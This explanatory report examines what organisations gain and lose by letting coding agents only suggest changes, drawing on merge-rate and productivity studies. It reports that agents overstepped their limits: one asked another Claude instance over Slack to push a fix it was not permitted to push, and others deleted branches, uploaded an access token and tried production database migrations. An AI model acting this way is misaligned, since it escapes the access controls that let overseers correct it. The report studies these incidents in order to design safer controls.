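# What is lost by restricting coding agents to suggesting changes rather than committing them

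## From suggestion to commit: what a coding agent may be allowed to do

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and works through a programming task in many steps. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. An organisation that adopts a coding agent has to decide how far the agent may take a change on its own. Many organisations choose a suggest-only arrangement, in which the agent may write the whole change but a person must accept it before it enters the team's shared code.

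When a coding agent may only suggest changes, each finished change waits for review, which takes up a skilled person's time. In return, the reviewer may stop a change that would have broken the product or opened it to attackers. The restriction is worthwhile for changes where the harm avoided outweighs the value lost to delay and review.

The benefit of the restriction and the loss it causes are both smaller than they first appear. Code that no person approves usually still has to pass automated tests, so the restriction prevents only the faults that a reviewer would catch and the tests would miss. The agent's work is kept while it waits for approval, so the organisation loses only the time spent waiting, the reviewer's hours, the good changes that nobody gets round to accepting, and perhaps some work that nobody requests because checking it would be too much trouble.

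### One small fix, from first edit to production

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but charges a customer for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. The shop's code checks for "more than 50" instead of "50 or more". A developer writes this up as an issue (a reported bug or task) and assigns it to an agent.

The code sits in a repository, which holds the project's files and their history. The agent starts by making a branch, which GitHub's glossary defines as a parallel version of the repository where work does not disturb the main version. The shared branch is usually called "main". On its own branch, the agent finds the comparison, corrects it, writes a test that puts exactly 50 euros in a basket, and runs the tests. Copilot's cloud agent does this on a machine that exists only for that session, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud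 agent*.

The agent then makes a commit, a recorded set of changes with a unique identifier, an author, a time and usually a short message. It pushes the commit, or sends it to the server's copy of the repository. The fix is now on record, but customers are still paying for delivery because main has not changed.

To change main, the agent or the developer opens a pull request, which GitHub describes as a proposal to merge changes from one branch into another. The pull request's page has a discussion area and a diff, which shows the lines the change would add or remove. In this example, the diff shows one altered comparison and one new test.

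A new pull request normally triggers automated tests and scans, a practice called continuous integration, or CI. For Copilot's pull requests, GitHub by default holds these checks until a person has looked at the change and clicked a button to approve them, because the workflows that run them may have access to passwords and keys. This also delays the test results. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove the approval step.

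Next a reviewer reads the diff and comments, asks for changes, or approves. Branch protection, a set of rules on the server, can block the merge until the checks have passed and someone has approved. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked Copilot, GitHub's own agent, for the change does not count. Another reviewer has to approve, so correcting one comparison takes two people's time.

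The merge applies the branch's changes to main. Deployment then puts the merged code into production, the machines that serve customers. Some teams deploy automatically after every merge, and others deploy on a schedule or by hand. The 50-euro basket ships free only after deployment.

If the fix breaks something else, such as the discount calculation, a developer can revert it. GitHub then opens a new pull request with one commit that undoes the merge, and under branch protection that pull request has to meet the same conditions as any other. The revert restores only the code, so customers who were overcharged in the meantime still need refunds.

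### Degrees of permission

An organisation can stop the agent at several points along this path. The most restrictive option is inline completion, where an assistant in the editor suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines as the developer types. The developer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing, then handles everything after that, including the branch, the commit message, the push and the pull request.

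At the next level of freedom, the agent edits files and runs commands itself, but only after the developer approves. By default, Claude Code requests approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Copilot's command-line version works much the same way, and GitHub's *Application card* for its agents calls the request a permission prompt. In the delivery example, the developer would separately approve the edit to the comparison, the new test, and the command that runs the tests.

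Developers can loosen this by approving certain tools in advance or switching the prompts off entirely. Anthropic also offers an intermediate setting, auto mode, in which a second AI model screens the riskier actions in the developer's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists the default rules, which let the agent push to the branch it is working on but block it from pushing directly to main or running a production deployment.

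A third arrangement drops the step-by-step approval and lets the agent work freely on a side branch. Copilot's cloud agent works this way, in the background. GitHub lets it change only the repository where it is working and push to only one branch, which cannot be main. A firewall restricts its outbound connections, and a session lasts at most 59 minutes. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, the person then decides whether to open a pull request, ask for more work or throw the result away. A developer can also tell the agent at the start to open the pull request itself.

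The next step is to let the agent merge changes. With Agent Merge, a feature of GitHub's Copilot desktop app, the agent repairs failing checks, resolves conflicts with other people's changes, responds to review comments, and merges as soon as the repository's rules permit. If those rules require a colleague's approval, the colleague still decides whether the change goes in, and the agent only performs the merge. If they require only passing checks, the change can reach the main branch without anyone having read it.

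A rule requiring one approval used to imply that a human would read the change, but now that depends on who may give the approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option for administrators to count an AI reviewer's approval toward the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths.

The widest permission is to deploy, which Anthropic withholds from the agent that investigates its production alerts. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes how the agent reads the production logs, finds the cause of a fault, writes the post-mortem and sometimes writes the code for a fix. It has permission to read the logs, write documents and post in company channels.

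After a model upgrade, this agent used Slack to ask another Claude instance, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that instructions to the model are not enough and that the boundary has to limit an agent's access and actions, including its access to other agents. The same reasoning applies to keeping an agent on a side branch. Credentials that cover only that branch prevent the agent from pushing to main, which it might one day do if it were only instructed not to.

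### What "suggest-only" covers

A coding agent is restricted to suggesting changes if a person has to accept its work before it is merged into the shared code. Hardly anyone in 2026 uses the term to rule out commits altogether, since agents constantly commit to side branches. The term covers inline completion, edits under permission prompts, and free work on a branch. It also covers an agent that carries out the merge after a person has approved the change. It excludes an agent that can merge without human approval, and one that can put its own changes into production.

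The human merge step is the point at which a person must approve or carry out the merge. Where this step falls affects how much is lost. The agent can try three versions of the delivery fix on its branch, run the tests on each and discard two without a reviewer, so it only has to wait for a person once the work is finished.

### Approving an action and approving a change

A permission prompt and a human merge step are different kinds of approval, though people discussing "human oversight" of agents often group them together. At a permission prompt, a person approves or rejects one action before the agent takes it. That person is usually the developer running the agent, who sees a command or an edit in the middle of a task and may face many more before the task ends. At the merge step, a person approves or rejects the finished change. The reviewer, often someone else, reads the whole diff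 alongside the test results and can return to it later.

Permission prompts and merge reviews also guard against different things. The examples Anthropic has published from its internal log of agent misbehaviour include an agent that deleted branches on the server after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations against a production database. A permission prompt can stop actions like these before they happen, but a merge review comes after the command has run, and the diff may not show what the command did.

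A developer who reviews edits one at a time can also miss an edit the agent should have made. Suppose the shop's invoicing code has its own copy of the delivery rule, with the same mistake. The developer could approve every edit, all of them correct, and never notice that the invoices still charge for delivery at 50 euros. Someone reading the finished change is more likely to ask where else the rule appears.

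Organisations can use either control without the other. Copilot's cloud agent works without a developer approving each command, but a person still decides whether to merge its changes. A lone developer may approve each of Claude Code's commands and then push the result straight to an unprotected main branch. The button that starts the checks on Copilot's pull requests appears on the pull request's page, but it belongs with the permission prompts because pressing it allows the checks to run without approving the merge.

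Evidence about one kind of approval therefore does not necessarily apply to the other. People who face a stream of prompts may start clicking through them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue, but that alone does not show that they skim diffs. Similarly, a finding that reviewers catch faulty logic in pull requests would not show that developers notice a destructive command. The two kinds of approval are still somewhat dependent. In auto mode, Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project without screening, partly because people can review those edits later through version control. That reason is sensible if somebody does review them, but much weaker if the agent may also merge on its own.

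### How much code is at stake

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share, since the remainder includes automatically generated code that no person typed. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

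Google's figure is close behind. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Google's engineers still approve that code.

Both companies sell the models, and neither is a typical employer of programmers. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a broader survey by Sonar of 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025. This measure is looser than Anthropic's because it relies on memory and includes code that people wrote with AI help, and it is a year older. Use of agents has since become widespread. JetBrains Research (2026), part of a company that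 makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90 per cent used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68 per cent daily.

The volume of code has also grown. Anthropic cites about one billion commits on GitHub in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace that would yield about fourteen times as many commits in a year as in 2025. The number of changes awaiting a reviewer is smaller than the number of commits, because one pull request can contain many commits.

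## How often agents' proposals are accepted, and what the rates mean

Code editors and GitHub record every decision to keep or refuse a proposal. Researchers use these records to calculate two rates, neither of which covers permission prompts. The acceptance rate, used for inline completion, is the share of suggestions shown that the developer accepts. The merge rate, used for pull requests, is the share of agents' pull requests that reach the target branch. Some merge rates are calculated from only a subset of those pull requests, such as the ones already merged or closed.

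Merge rates alone are not a reliable guide to whether an organisation should keep a human merge step. They depend on the quality of the changes, how carefully people review them, and a good deal of housekeeping unrelated to either. It could therefore be wrong to conclude that the step is a formality because people accept nearly everything, or that it keeps bad code out because they refuse a lot.

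### Suggestions in the editor

The early figures come from the free technical preview of GitHub Copilot, when it only completed code in the editor. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched survey answers from 2,047 users with four weeks of their usage data and reported an acceptance rate of 27 per cent. An older completion system, IntelliCode Compose, had reached 10 per cent. These figures are too old to show how good a 2026 agent is, but the data behind them show what an acceptance rate leaves out.

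Over the four weeks, the average developer saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504. Ten minutes after acceptance, 382 of the 504 were still in the file with less than a third of their text changed, including 241 that were exactly as Copilot had written them. Copilot's success rate was therefore 27 per cent of the suggestions shown if success means being accepted, 20 per cent if it means remaining mostly unchanged after ten minutes, and 13 per cent if it means remaining completely unchanged.

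The gap is so wide because accepting takes one keystroke. A developer may accept a suggestion for its outline and rewrite the middle, or may notice a minute later that it is wrong. In the second case, the developer has spent time reading and deleting the code, yet the suggestion counts as a success in the acceptance rate. An edited suggestion can still be useful, though. Acceptance tracked developers' own sense of their productivity slightly better than any measure of survival did, although the correlation was only 0.24. Ziegler and colleagues thought a template worth tinkering with could help more than a perfect but obvious line.

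They also warned against trying to maximize the acceptance rate. If Copilot cut each suggestion in half and offered the halves in turn, one acceptance would probably become two, with few extra rejections and no benefit to the developer. A manager who set a target for merge rates would encourage the same kind of splitting in pull requests.

### Merge rates for pull requests

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, from 157 open-source projects, with 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. The researchers found the Claude Code pull requests by searching GitHub for the line "Generated with Claude Code". They covered the period from the tool's release on 24 February 2025 to 30 April 2025 and left out pull requests that were still open. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, merged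 475 (83.8 per cent) of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0 per cent of the human ones.

Of those 475 merged pull requests, 261 (54.9 per cent) went in as a single commit, with no changes after the pull request was opened. The figure for human pull requests was 58.5 per cent, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Those 261 make up 46 per cent of all 567 proposals. Even that share may overstate what Claude Code did alone, because the developer could have corrected the code before opening the pull request.

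The other 214 merged pull requests received further commits before merging. About 45 per cent of these received bug fixes, 27 per cent documentation changes and 22 per cent style changes, and some received more than one kind. Many of the bug fixes corrected places where Claude Code's version had handled errors too leniently. In one case, its code only gave a warning when a file operation failed, and the revision made the program stop.

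Most later studies draw on the dataset from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) had opened in 116,211 repositories by 1 August 2025. Researchers usually work with a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Stars are GitHub's version of bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity.

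Different teams have got quite different merge rates out of this subset. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, counted every pull request and found that maintainers had merged 71.5 per cent and closed 21.6 per cent without merging, while 6.9 per cent were still open. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, left out the open ones. The count in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) is narrower again. It covers only closed pull requests that had drawn a review or comment from someone other than their creator, in projects with one of two permissive licences. The choice matters a great deal for Devin and Copilot:

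| Pull requests in the denominator | Devin | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| All, including open ones (Nachuma and Zibran) | 53.8% | 43.0% |
| Merged or closed (Nakashima and colleagues) | 55.5% | 55.0% |
| Closed, with outside review or comment (*Comparing AI Coding Agents*) | 61.6% | 68.0% |

Copilot's merge rate is eleven points below Devin's if undecided pull requests are counted as unmerged, but six points above it if they are excluded. Copilot's pull requests in the dataset begin only on 19 May 2025, and about a fifth of them were still undecided when collection stopped. Codex did far better than either, with 85.8 per cent of its decided pull requests merged, slightly above the 82.6 per cent that Nakashima and colleagues found for human ones.

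A pooled rate may also mostly describe a handful of projects. In the pool of 19,403 AIDev pull requests behind *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), one repository supplied 39.3 per cent and the top two supplied 57.5 per cent. This matters because projects treat agents differently. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared agent and human pull requests in the same 280 repositories and found that the variance in rejection between repositories was 2.39 times as large for agents as for people. A company therefore has little reason to expect the average rate in its own repositories.

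*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) looks at who reviews agents' pull requests. It covers 25,264 pull requests that Copilot, Codex and Claude Code opened in 2,361 AIDev repositories between May and July 2025, again leaving out those still open. Raida told Help Net Security (*Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*) that 81.2 per cent were merged where one person handled the review and 80.3 per cent where several people reviewed or added commits.

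Extra reviewers may still make a difference despite this near tie. The two groups reviewed different work, since features were the most common type for lone reviewers and fixes the most common for groups. Several reviewers might also greatly improve a change before merging it, which would not affect the merge rate. The data stop at the merge, so they would not show any difference in faults discovered later.

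### Why proposals fail

A maintainer who closes a pull request without merging it has often made no judgement about the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, took closed AIDev pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars and removed those that only bots had reviewed. They read 717 of the remaining 9,799, and two people independently classified each one.

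Maintainers had rejected 353 of the 717 pull requests. Of these, 126 (35.7 per cent) showed evidence of a fault by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2 per cent) were rejected for workflow reasons, for example because someone else had already solved the problem, the pull request had gone stale, or a developer had opened it only as a test. For the remaining 117 (33.1 per cent), the researchers found no reason in the comments, the test results or the way the pull request had closed.

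Nakashima and colleagues found an even larger share of rejections without a stated reason. They read the discussions on 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people, and 67.9 per cent gave no reason. The share was only slightly lower for people's pull requests, at 62.4 per cent. They probably found fewer reasons because they relied on the discussion alone, without the test results and other traces that Peralta and colleagues used. Some of the reasons they did find were trivial. Inactivity accounted for 32.1 per cent of Devin's rejections, and Devin can close its own pull requests after a week without activity. One developer closed a Copilot pull request, saying it had just been an experiment.

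These classifications allow a rough estimate of how often maintainers reject bad code. Maintainers rejected 3,620 of the 9,799 pull requests, or 37 per cent. If the hand-read sample is representative, about 13 per cent of all the pull requests were rejected and had a visible agent fault. Even if every unexplained rejection also involved a fault, the share would rise only to about 25 per cent. Some of the faults also caused tests to fail, so the share that only a human reviewer would have stopped is smaller, but the study doesn't show by how much.

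Reviewers also repaired some changes before merging them. Of the 364 merged pull requests in the sample, reviewers added their own commits to 28 (7.7 per cent), and the agent revised another 28 after feedback. These repairs commonly dealt with missing tests, the configuration of automated checks or a project's own conventions, rather than the core of the change. Another 288 (79.1 per cent) had no visible exchange, and the remaining 20 were unclear. The 288 could include both changes that reviewers read and approved without comment and changes that they merged without reading.

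Reviewers were visibly involved in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but in only one of Codex's 167. Peralta and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the projects in which people use each agent, because reviewers on some projects apply stricter checks and routinely send work back. The overall share of 15.4 per cent is well below the 45 per cent of merged Claude Code pull requests that received further commits in the study by Watanabe and colleagues. That study counted any later commit, whoever prompted it, while the 15.4 per cent includes only pull requests with evidence that a reviewer stepped in.

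### Maintainers' verdicts on changes that pass the tests

None of these studies can establish what a maintainer would have decided after reading every change properly. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, came closer in an experiment published in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks built from real issues in open-source projects, on which an agent succeeds if its change passes a set of tests. METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers would merge the changes that passed.

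METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, a documentation tool, and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they rarely were. The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their own projects, and did not know who or what had written each change. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers judged their reviews good.

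The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, mixed in with the AI-written ones. They accepted only 68 per cent of these. An agent that wrote exactly what the human developers had written would have been accepted at the same rate. The maintainers judged most of the rejected changes nearly good enough, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches, on which maintainers' tastes differ.

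METR corrected for this by dividing each agent's score by 68 per cent. If maintainers would merge 34 per cent of an agent's attempts, for example, its corrected score is 50 per cent, because that is half the rate for the human changes. After the correction, the agents' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers, compared with 35 points before it. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

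The correction assumes that maintainers are equally strict about both kinds of change. It also rests on a sample of only 47 changes, so the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent, and the corrected score in the example could be anywhere from 42 to 62 per cent. There is little doubt that a gap exists, but "half" is a rough figure.

The maintainers' objections varied in seriousness. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's standards, and merging these gradually makes the code harder to maintain. Other changes broke existing code, or passed the tests without fixing the original problem. Customers could run into these faults, and they matter most to the case for keeping a person at the merge step.

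There are two strong reasons not to apply the result directly to agents in use today. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, whereas a human developer would normally read the objections and try again. Many of the refused changes might have needed only one more round, and METR did not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. The study also used old models, namely Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. Code quality was already improving from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study.

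The setting was also artificial in that the maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) later described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or their solutions have entered models' training data.

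Even so, attentive reviewers refused many changes that had passed every test, while maintainers in the field merge about four out of five agent pull requests. Developers there choose which tasks to give an agent, can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it, and can ask for revisions. These are good reasons for a higher merge rate, but merging changes without reading them also raises it.

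### Two teams that merge 90 per cent

Suppose two teams each receive 100 pull requests from their agents in a month and merge 90 of them. A change counts as faulty here if it contains a mistake that an attentive reviewer should not let through.

On the careful team, 92 of the agent's changes are sound. Reviewers read every change, stop seven of the eight faulty ones, and close three sound ones because someone had already done the same work. On the other team, 20 of the changes are faulty, and nobody reads any of the changes. A bot closes ten stale pull requests, eight sound and two faulty, and the rest are merged.

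| | Careful team | Team that reads nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes merged | 89 of 92 | 72 of 80 |
| Faulty changes merged | 1 of 8 | 18 of 20 |
| Merge rate | 90% | 90% |

The same thing can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are faulty, *d* the detection rate (the share of faulty proposals that the team stops) and *f* the share of sound proposals that it turns away. Then:

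merge rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *d*)

The merge rate gives one equation with three unknowns, so very different teams can have the same rate. At the careful team, *d* is 87.5 per cent and *f* is about 3 per cent. At the other team, both are 10 per cent because the bot's choices don't depend on quality.

Russo found that 57.7 per cent of merged agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset were merged within six minutes of being opened, although a developer may have read the code before opening the pull request. The share of agent pull requests merged without any recorded review had fallen from over half to about 12 per cent by February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). A merge rate from mid-2025 may therefore reflect laxer review than the same rate would today.

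Telling the two teams apart requires following their changes after the merge and counting the faults that appear. The careful team would find one in its 90 merged changes and the other team 18, if both looked for long enough. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) made this kind of measurement on AIDev in *Who Finishes the Job?*. They used an AI judge, whose decisions they checked against human ones, to find later pull requests that repaired the specific change an earlier one had made. Within 30 days, 4.5 per cent of 4,505 merged agent pull requests had received such a fix. In the same repositories over the same period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

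The 4.5 per cent figure covers only repairs, so the fault rate is likely to be higher. It leaves out faults that nobody noticed within a month or that a developer fixed without a pull request. Counting every later fix that touched one of the same files would raise the figure to 22.9 per cent, but many of those fixes had nothing to do with the earlier change. Revert rates are also an imperfect measure of faults, because teams undo changes for other reasons too.

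Even an accurate count of faults found after merging would not show how much the reviewers contributed, because a team with an excellent agent could merge its changes unread and still find only one fault in 90. To measure the reviewers' contribution, the team would have to give independent examiners a random sample of both merged and rejected pull requests, without telling them which were which. The examiners would find that a careful team had rejected most of its faulty changes, while a team that reads nothing had merged most of them.

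## What productivity studies show when a person accepts every change

Most productivity studies compare developers who use an AI tool with those who don't, or the same developers with and without it. In nearly all of them, people still decide what happens to the AI's work. The results therefore measure how much AI helps under something close to a suggest-only arrangement, but not how much more it would help if it could merge changes. Most of the 2026 evidence still points to a gain, but a far smaller one than the growth in code would suggest.

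### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known result, now mainly of historical interest, comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

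Across 246 tasks, developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval, 2 to 39 per cent longer). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent.

To find out where the time went, the researchers labelled 84 hours of screen recordings from 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for the model (4 per cent of their time) and reviewed or cleaned up its output (9 per cent). They were also idle slightly more often.

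Checking the AI's work does not account for all of the slowdown. On these figures, a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and would still have taken about 104 with no reviewing or waiting. The developers could hardly have skipped the reviewing, since they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and most reported making major changes to its code.

The trial also could not measure what is lost by requiring a human to merge changes. With or without AI, a developer opened a pull request, usually had a colleague review it, made any changes the colleague wanted, and merged it. METR counted the hours the developer worked before and after the review, but not the time the pull request spent waiting for review or the time the colleague spent reviewing it.

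Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from large, mature projects whose developers knew them very well. They also expected that more reliable models could speed up the same developers on the same projects.

### The follow-up, and why METR distrusts it

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, and METR again chose at random the tasks on which they could use AI. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI changed the time per task by −18 per cent for the returning developers (interval −38 to +9) and by −4 per cent for the new ones (interval −15 to +9). Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but the intervals include zero.

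METR treats these numbers as very weak evidence because some developers stayed out of the experiment and others withheld tasks from it. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made it easier to decline to take part. Among developers METR surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

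Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25 per cent overall. If the developer leaves out of the experiment three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the remaining seven drops to about 14 per cent.

The remaining tasks had problems too. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, struggled to say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

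The blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much larger the speed-up would be without selection effects. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reports a speed-up of 6 per cent when all the developers are pooled, with 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5 per cent on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the biggest gainers in the data, which raised the estimate to roughly 20 per cent. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect, so this is a rough guess at how far selection could have lowered the measured speed-up.

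METR has also tried methods that don't require anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff in January 2026 and estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. An AI judge estimated the times for unaided work, and the method covers only tasks that people had chosen to give to Claude.

In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the medians for the three questions about value were only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap would make sense if people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that once took far longer to build but matters little to the project. These figures are self-reported, which METR's 2025 trial gives reason to distrust, and METR's own staff, who know that trial best, reported the smallest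 gains in value.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes its latest experiment, a pilot in which participants did not choose their task. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, or further training, an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large difference between two models, but the pilot had no group working without AI and did not vary what the agent could merge.

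### Field experiments and company rollouts

In the largest randomised experiments, Cui and colleagues gave developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code in the editor. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the experiments covered 4,867 developers and found an average gain of 26 per cent, concentrated among junior staff. Senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing measurable, which fits METR's early-2025 result.

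That average is about half the 55 per cent in GitHub's own early experiment. *Vibe Coding* (2026) recounts that experiment, in which 95 developers built one simple web server. Results for individual companies were below that average. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites increases in weekly pull requests of 12.9 to 21.8 per cent at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7 per cent at Accenture.

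The most detailed evidence on current agents comes from Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers who used Claude Code or the command-line version of Copilot in the week of 5 January 2026. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, based on the engineers' own past output and the output of colleagues who never used either tool. Over roughly the next four months, the adopters merged 24.0 per cent more than the estimate (95 per cent interval 14.5 to 33.7). Both groups already had Copilot in their editors, so the figure measures the effect of adding command-line agents to editor-based Copilot.

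The engineers chose whether to use the tools. Those who had averaged two or more pull requests a week in the preceding months had 34 per cent higher odds of trying command-line Copilot than those who had opened none, and were also more likely to keep using it. In a simple comparison of users with non-users, some of this existing difference would therefore look like an effect of the tool.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues avoided that mistake by starting from the adopters' earlier output. They also ran the same analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, when there should have been no effect, and found a change of −1.1 per cent (interval −10.6 to +8.6). This result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out something that affected only the adopters from January, such as a product launch that gave them more work.

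A second analysis covered a wider group, active engineers who had used either tool at any point between 5 January and 29 April. They merged 50.1 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on five or more days than in weeks when they did not use them. This is weaker evidence, because a week full of small, easy changes could increase both agent use and merges. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and acknowledge that this may have influenced their interpretation.

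Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied 718 firms, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). After adopting coding agents, the firms wrote about 30 per cent more lines of code but did not resolve significantly more issues in Jira, a task tracker. Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although the pull requests had not grown. This suggests that the drafts were worse, but some firms may also have tightened their approval rules after outages, which could explain part of the increase.

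The two studies can both be right. An issue may take one pull request or five, so developers can merge more pull requests without closing more issues. A result that is not statistically significant also does not rule out a modest gain.

In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks its users in Claude Code had to fall back on an older model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption to compare models in everyday work in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). As Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports, losing the better model barely affected how much work developers merged, whereas adopting a coding agent in the first place had a much larger effect.

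This is hard to reconcile with METR's speed-up of 1.8 times, even allowing for the different older model, unless something besides the model limits how much gets merged. That limit may be human review, but it may also be the supply of tasks worth doing. Two and a half weeks may also have been too short for a difference to appear.

### Why counts of code and pull requests mislead

Anthropic reports a much larger change among its own engineers. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat for four years and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste.

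The timing alone doesn't show that looser restrictions caused the rise, because the models were improving over the same period. The new permission was also to run code, which an agent can have under a suggest-only arrangement. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work throughout the increase. If anything, the figure suggests that the amount of code can grow enormously while people still review it.

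Anthropic says that eightfold is almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate by how much. The model treats a researcher's output *Y* as a combination of code, *C*, and everything else the job requires, *N*:

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If *N* stays the same and the amount of code grows by a factor of *M*, output grows by a factor of *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and half the time spent on coding, research output grows only by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, even if each new line is as useful as an old one.

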